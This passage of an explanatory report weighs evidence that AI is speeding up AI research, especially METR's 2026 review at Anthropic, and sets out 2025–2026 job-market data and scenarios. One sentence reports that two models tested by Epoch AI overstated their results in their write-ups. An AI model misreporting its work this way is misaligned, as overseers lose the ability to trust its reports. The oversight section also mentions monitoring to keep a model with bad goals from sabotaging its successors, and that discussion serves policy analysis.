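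The loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also the slowest to start. A value of r below 1 would make a sudden explosion unlikely, but a gradual one could still happen over years. The type of explosion would also affect who gained power. Forethought expects a software explosion to favour whoever owns the best AI and the chips to run it, most likely in the United States. One that needed better chips would also involve countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, and one that needed new factories might favour China because of its large industrial base.

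### Does the feedback already sustain itself?

Automation is not complete, so r alone cannot show whether AI research is accelerating today. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help is already strong enough to keep progress speeding up without extra staff or chips. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Their condition is

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software progress) > 1

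When AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles. The second and third terms then multiply to 1, so the condition becomes Eth and Davidson's requirement that r exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 for the present, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They put the third term at 6.5, where one unit of progress multiplies efficiency by about 2.7. The feedback then sustains itself if each extra index point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

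Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score increases engineers' productivity by at most about 9 per cent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers exaggerated, so the real gain per point was probably smaller.

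This calculation is useful, but its result depends heavily on r. If r were 2, which is within Eth and Davidson's range, each point would need to add only 8 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. If r were 0.5, each point would need to add 31 per cent. The estimate is also an average over more than a year in which models became much more useful to researchers, so the latest points may add more than the early ones. In their own summary of the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

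An acceleration could also start and then stop at a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others, and is especially helpful where results are easy to check.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a California non-profit that tests AI systems, looked for direct evidence in 2026 of whether AI was speeding up AI research. In May, it had already judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's conclusion that automated research posed little risk (METR, 2026). One of its complaints was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

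METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what they saw, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and software efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

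On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for problems with the index, METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

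METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) faster than before. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace doubled, progress without AI's help would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

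The finding that progress sped up is much more secure than the guess about why. Progress can accelerate for other reasons, as it did when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that these models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures it examined. METR also thought that other causes played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

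Staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company equally. *My picture of the present in AI*, an analysis from before METR's report, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less because engineering is just one part of research, which also needs experiments, and because AI improves through more chips and data as well as through better methods.

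METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used it extensively. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the explanation of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that describing what drove the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The worry is reasonable, but withholding the details also suited a company that had commercial secrets and was preparing to go public. Because of the cuts, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself was unsure how to interpret some of what it saw.

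The index measures performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much better the models became at other work. The baseline years may also have been unusually slow, and although the pace has doubled once, it may not double again. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its answer.

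### Help with research and doing it alone

Anthropic has reported a rapid increase in the share of its research work done by its AI model, Claude. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In a securities filing in October, it reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

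The code figure is probably accurate, but it is only weak evidence of faster research, since a company can write ten times as much code without learning ten times as fast. In a short paper in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa considers an earlier figure, that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Another outside researcher, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought a true fourfold productivity gain very unlikely.

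The 26 per cent figure is more relevant, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR's interviews suggest a more modest effect, with AI speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Mowshowitz reports an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The trend could slow, because the first quarter of the work was presumably the easiest to hand over, and the tasks left until last may be the ones AI does worst.

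In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

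By July 2026, other AI agents had worked on two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both sets of results.

Epoch AI and METR could both be right. A model that cannot invent a good training method may still write the code, run the tests and find the faults for someone who can. Anthropic also has stronger models than the ones Epoch AI tested, and it can spend far more than a few thousand dollars on a research problem. Epoch AI's test is therefore good evidence that models available in 2026 could not replace the best researchers, but weak evidence of how much the models helped those researchers. The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because, as long as people must supply the ideas, the number of people who can do so limits the pace.

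### Does success in mathematics carry over?

The best argument that AI will soon supply ideas too comes from mathematics. AI solved the problem about fluid flow and played a central part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found that proof with Claude and released it in November 2026. Until recently, many people would have said that such problems required a kind of originality that machines lacked.

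But a computer can check every step of a proof, so an AI system can try a vast number of approaches and keep only what works. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked like this and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume this will end in superintelligence. They think how soon AI's effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

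AI research lies between a proof and an open-ended task. Anyone can measure whether a change makes a program run faster, and AI already does well at such improvements. Testing a new network design in a very large model may take months and a great deal of money, so somebody has to decide which designs to test. This supports what Kapoor and his co-authors say about ideas. Their point about organisations applies better to hospitals, courts and most other employers than to AI companies, which adopt their own models at once and have few customs or regulations to slow them down.

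Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate on tasks with checkable answers than on all tasks. AI could then make breakthroughs in mathematics and software while progress in messier work stayed slow. They add that this might not last, because an AI system that was good only at improving software might discover how to learn quickly from very little data, which would help it with everything else. Until then, a narrow intelligence explosion could leave most jobs much as they were.

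In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into a developer that works alone, but the researchers disagreed about what would come next, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers know more about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build AI developers that work alone.

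In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), another of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance the field.

### Watching the process or slowing it down

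Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at research for their own use, out of public view. Anthropic's records fit that expectation. The models behind much of the acceleration that METR measured had not been released, and most governments and customers first learn what a model can do when its developer releases it. A rule that requires tests only before a public launch would miss unreleased models. Rules based on how many chips a company uses would also miss a software explosion, in which AI improves while the number of chips stays the same.

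Eth and Davidson therefore want companies to measure the progress of their software and report it to trusted outsiders. They also want companies to test how well a model can do AI research before training or using it. Companies would agree in advance not to exceed a set pace, perhaps five times the recent rate, without extra protection. That protection would include security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model, monitoring to stop a model with bad goals from sabotaging its successors, and outside approval of the most important decisions.

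Nobody needs to know r to apply a threshold like this. But it does require honest and fast measurement, because a company whose progress was accelerating might pass the limit before anyone finished the calculation. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and in that time Anthropic completed at least one new model.

Better public data would help as well. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. McCandlish's argument applies to some of this data, since rivals could learn from it, but publishing the share of advances due to AI would reveal much less than describing the advances. Mowshowitz goes further and favours having the United States Congress use its legal powers to obtain METR's full report, an idea he credits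 to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

Almost all of the 25 researchers supported more transparency, but they were split on whether governments should set binding limits on companies. Measurement has wide support partly because it does not commit anyone to stopping. Even if a company reported that its research had become five times as fast, someone would still need the authority and the will to act.

On 12 September 2026, while METR's staff were still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

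Amodei proposed that everyone slow down together, and a company can consistently want that while refusing to slow down alone. His proposal was therefore not necessarily hypocritical, even though his own company was moving twice as fast as a year before. The faster AI research goes, the further a company falls behind if it pauses alone. If a rival's progress has doubled in speed, a six-month pause puts a company behind by what used to be a year's work. For the same reason, each company has more to gain by breaking a voluntary agreement, and the agreement would need some way of checking what happens inside laboratories. METR's visit shows that such checks are possible when a company cooperates. METR's evidence ends on 29 October, less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, which is too soon to tell whether anyone slowed down.

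## 2025 and 2026: what has happened to jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). The five years end in May 2030, so it is too early to say that he was wrong, but his numbers are specific enough to check. The forecast will look right if American unemployment passes 10 per cent while output keeps growing and most of the losses are in work that AI has taken over. A recession could push unemployment just as high, but output would fall. If most entry-level office jobs still exist in 2030, he will have been wrong about them whatever the unemployment rate is.

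So far the official figures are far below his. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). About 6.9 million people were unemployed, and a rate of 10 per cent would mean ten million more. In *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, the economist Luis Garicano points out that a rate of 4.1 per cent is half a point higher than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999. He also sees no sign yet of a job apocalypse.

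A low unemployment rate can hide weak hiring. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* reports that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in a year. Retirement and tighter immigration probably explain part of that decline. Even if all of those people were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be only about 4.6 per cent.

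AI has also created jobs. In October, companies were spending a record $105 billion a year on building data centres. Partly because of this boom, factories and construction firms had added almost 200,000 jobs in 2026 after cutting 117,000 the year before, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Many of these jobs will end when construction is finished.

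### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched study of AI and jobs, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings produced with GPT-4, and divides them into five groups.

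They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. By June 2026, their employment had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

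Few of these young people lost a job to AI. Workers left or lost their jobs less often than before in both exposed and unexposed occupations, but firms hired fewer beginners in the exposed ones. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do tasks for them, while youth employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), which updates the results every month, shows the opposite pattern among home health aides, whose physical and personal work AI barely affects, with the youngest workers seeing the largest gains.

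Losses like these could not produce Amodei's unemployment figure without large losses among experienced workers too. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If half of those jobs disappeared and none of the workers who lost them found other work, unemployment would rise by less than three percentage points.

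ADP's customers are not typical of American employers, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses government records to compare industries in each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

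In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a broader report. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises its findings. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

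The 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. It might not have, since the labour force has recently been shrinking.

Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalism, teaching and software development, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with those whose employers did not. They found average effects on pay and hours close to zero and could rule out any larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

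The Danish study has the advantage of direct data on who used AI, which in the payroll study has to be inferred from people's occupations. But its data end in 2024, before AI agents could finish tasks that take a skilled person a day. It also surveyed people who already had jobs, so it provides little evidence about people looking for their first one. Both results could be correct if AI has so far not affected existing workers but has made it harder for others to get hired.

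### Why the cause is hard to identify

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Many technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and were already cutting back when ChatGPT appeared. Both changes affected some of the office jobs that AI can help with. In the Census Bureau paper, hiring began to fall immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is suspiciously early, because few firms could have reorganised junior jobs around a chatbot within weeks.

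When hiring slows for any reason, young people suffer most because they still need to find jobs, while experienced workers can stay in the ones they have.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms in the data since 2018.

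| What the comparison allows for | Difference in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when technology firms are excluded. Adjusting for education changes the result far more. After adjusting for all three factors, the gap is less than half as large, and its margin of error includes zero.

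Something unrelated to AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. Or AI may have reduced it, because language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach and beginners rely on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against the first explanation. They still describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

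Results also depend on how researchers measure exposure. Some measures estimate what AI could do and others record what people use it for, and the two can rank occupations differently. The kind of use researchers count also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the occupations where people most often hand whole tasks to Claude have lost young workers, while those where people most often use it as an assistant are among the fastest growing. A study that combined the two kinds of use could easily find no effect.

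### Call centres and radiologists

Call centres should be among the first employers to shrink, since chatbots can answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In each of the last eight quarters there were fewer workers than a year earlier, which had not happened in any previous quarter since 2009.

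The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, has had no such decline. Punongbayan, in *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, cites industry figures showing that employment in contact centres and related businesses there grew by about 60,000 in 2025, or nearly 4 per cent, to 1.68 million. The two sets of figures are compatible if companies in rich countries are closing call centres and moving some of the remaining work to cheaper places. Growth in the Philippines might also have been faster without AI.

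Punongbayan mentions a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. An employer would then need 13 per cent fewer staff to resolve the same number of problems. Employment would stay the same only if lower costs brought in about 15 per cent more work. That is easier for one country than for the whole world, because one country can win contracts from others.

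Radiology is a better example of a job that outlasted a forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have now passed. In *Works in Progress* (2025), Deena Mousa reported that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. By then, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

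Mousa gives several reasons. Most of the models detect only a few conditions, and they often do worse in hospitals unlike those whose scans they were trained on. Regulators and insurers usually want a doctor to take responsibility for the result. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on other work such as talking to patients and colleagues, teaching, and supervising scans.

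If AI did all the interpreting, each radiologist could handle about 56 per cent more patients. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists as they do now if the number of scans also rose by 56 per cent, which is plausible because doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper.

In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had been talking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His mistake was partly to treat one task as the whole job, and anyone who predicts the end of an occupation from a test score risks repeating it. But radiologists have kept their jobs because machines cannot yet do the other 64 per cent of the job and because the law requires a human. Their continued employment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if either changed.

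### A disagreement inside Anthropic

Amodei's position has shifted. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass with no work or very low pay. In May he was more hopeful, suggesting that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10 per cent and become ten times as productive. In June he again said that large and lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

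His argument in May is a version of the compensation argument, and it holds only if customers want about ten times as much of what the workers produce.

In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He noted that no occupation in the Labor Department's database had all its tasks handled by Claude. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

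Lichtenberg presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory described the present and the next twelve months, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. McCrory's evidence does count against the early part of Amodei's range, and against any suggestion that AI is already replacing office workers on a large scale.

His comparison also misses unemployed people who have never had a job, because official statistics classify the unemployed by their last occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are worried about people in this group, namely graduates who cannot find a first job. A month before McCrory wrote, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its economic policy framework that employment of entry-level workers had grown more slowly in the most exposed occupations.

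Anthropic also gains when investors believe its models can replace workers. According to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, the company implied in a filing before its IPO that its potential market was worth $40 trillion a year, a figure it based largely on the pay of knowledge workers around the world. This incentive is a reason to check Amodei's warnings against independent data, though it doesn't make them false.

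### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, McCrory and four colleagues published scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme one, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues chose the assumptions in the first three rows of the table, and their model produced the rest. They compare GDP and wages with what both would have been without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
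|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

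Only the extreme scenario reaches the range Amodei gave. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers produced results close to those of the substantial scenario.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026. AI can help with about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, and people use it for about a tenth of that work, so it is involved in 1.4 per cent of all tasks. That share roughly triples by 2030 in the modest scenario and grows more than twentyfold in the extreme one. The scenarios differ little until the end of 2027, so current data fit all three. McCrory told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

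The unemployment figures also depend on how quickly pay adjusts. If wages in cognitive occupations could fall freely in the extreme scenario, overall unemployment would be 3.1 per cent, but those wages would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. Unemployment could therefore be lower than it is now even if office workers were much worse off, so a test of Amodei's forecast needs to include pay as well.

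Servaas Storm, an economist quoted by Truthdig, thinks rapid growth with mass unemployment is impossible because people without jobs cannot buy what the machines produce. Korinek and colleagues admit that their model leaves out this effect. But total pay in their extreme scenario is about the same as it would have been without AI, because gains in other occupations offset the losses of office workers. The extra output all goes to owners of capital, so Storm's objection depends on whether they would spend or invest it. His stronger objection is that productivity has never grown as fast as the scenario requires, although the scenario is meant to be unprecedented.

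The scenario is also connected to the singularity. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public guide to the scenarios, says the extreme case would probably result from AI that improves itself. The model takes the rapid improvement as given and calculates the effect on jobs.

### Warnings from economists and the Federal Reserve

On 13 July 2026 Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, released a statement that institutions "must act now" to prepare for AI's effects on the economy. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the signers included more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel prize winners, and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks that include large-scale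 job displacement.

The four-sentence statement calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, but it does not endorse a specific policy, such as an income guarantee or a tax on capital. That is presumably why so many people who disagree about policy could sign it. It shows that many leading economists now take the possibility of large-scale displacement seriously, but it gives no probability.

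Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, said at a conference in San Francisco in November that automation could push unemployment up, according to the trade publication People Matters, citing Reuters. He also said that if AI disappointed, investors would lose money, share prices would fall, and unemployment would rise more noticeably in the slump that followed. The economy would eventually recover, but without the productivity gains.

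Unemployment could therefore rise because AI succeeds or because it fails, and the two would call for different responses. The Federal Reserve can fight a slump by cutting interest rates to encourage spending and hiring, but lower rates would do much less for workers whom machines could replace at lower cost. Warsh said that the Fed's role was "neither advocacy nor opposition", and the Fed has convened a group of experts to study what AI will mean for employment and productivity. Its main concern for now is inflation. Economists at the consultancy EY-Parthenon expected it to raise interest rates in December, which could slow hiring in 2027 and make the effect of AI even harder to isolate.

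### How much the data reveal about full automation

Employment figures from 2026 can rule out the idea that AI has already put large numbers of Americans out of work. But they cannot show how close full automation is, because in Korinek and Suh's task model wages keep rising until shortly before they collapse. Both Amodei and his critics should expect low unemployment today, so it does little to settle their argument about 2030.

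Other figures would be more informative, such as the employment of experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI. It grew by about 10 per cent for people aged 35 to 49, which suggests that employers still need judgement that AI lacks. A sustained fall would suggest that AI was acquiring that judgement.

Pay in manual and caring jobs is also worth watching. If AI replaces only office work, wages in other occupations should rise, as they do in all three of Anthropic's scenarios. Under full automation, machines would compete for manual and caring work too.

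Productivity is another test, because output per hour should jump if machines replace many people and production does not fall. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* reports that productivity grew by more than 3 per cent a year when computers and the internet spread, but at an annual rate of only 0.8 per cent in the latest quarter it covers. A single quarter is unreliable, but this one shows no sign of mass replacement.

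The shortage of entry-level jobs could cause trouble even if full automation never comes. Junior staff learn by doing the routine tasks that AI now does for their employers. If AI stops improving before it can do senior people's work, employers in the 2030s will be short of experienced workers because they trained too few.
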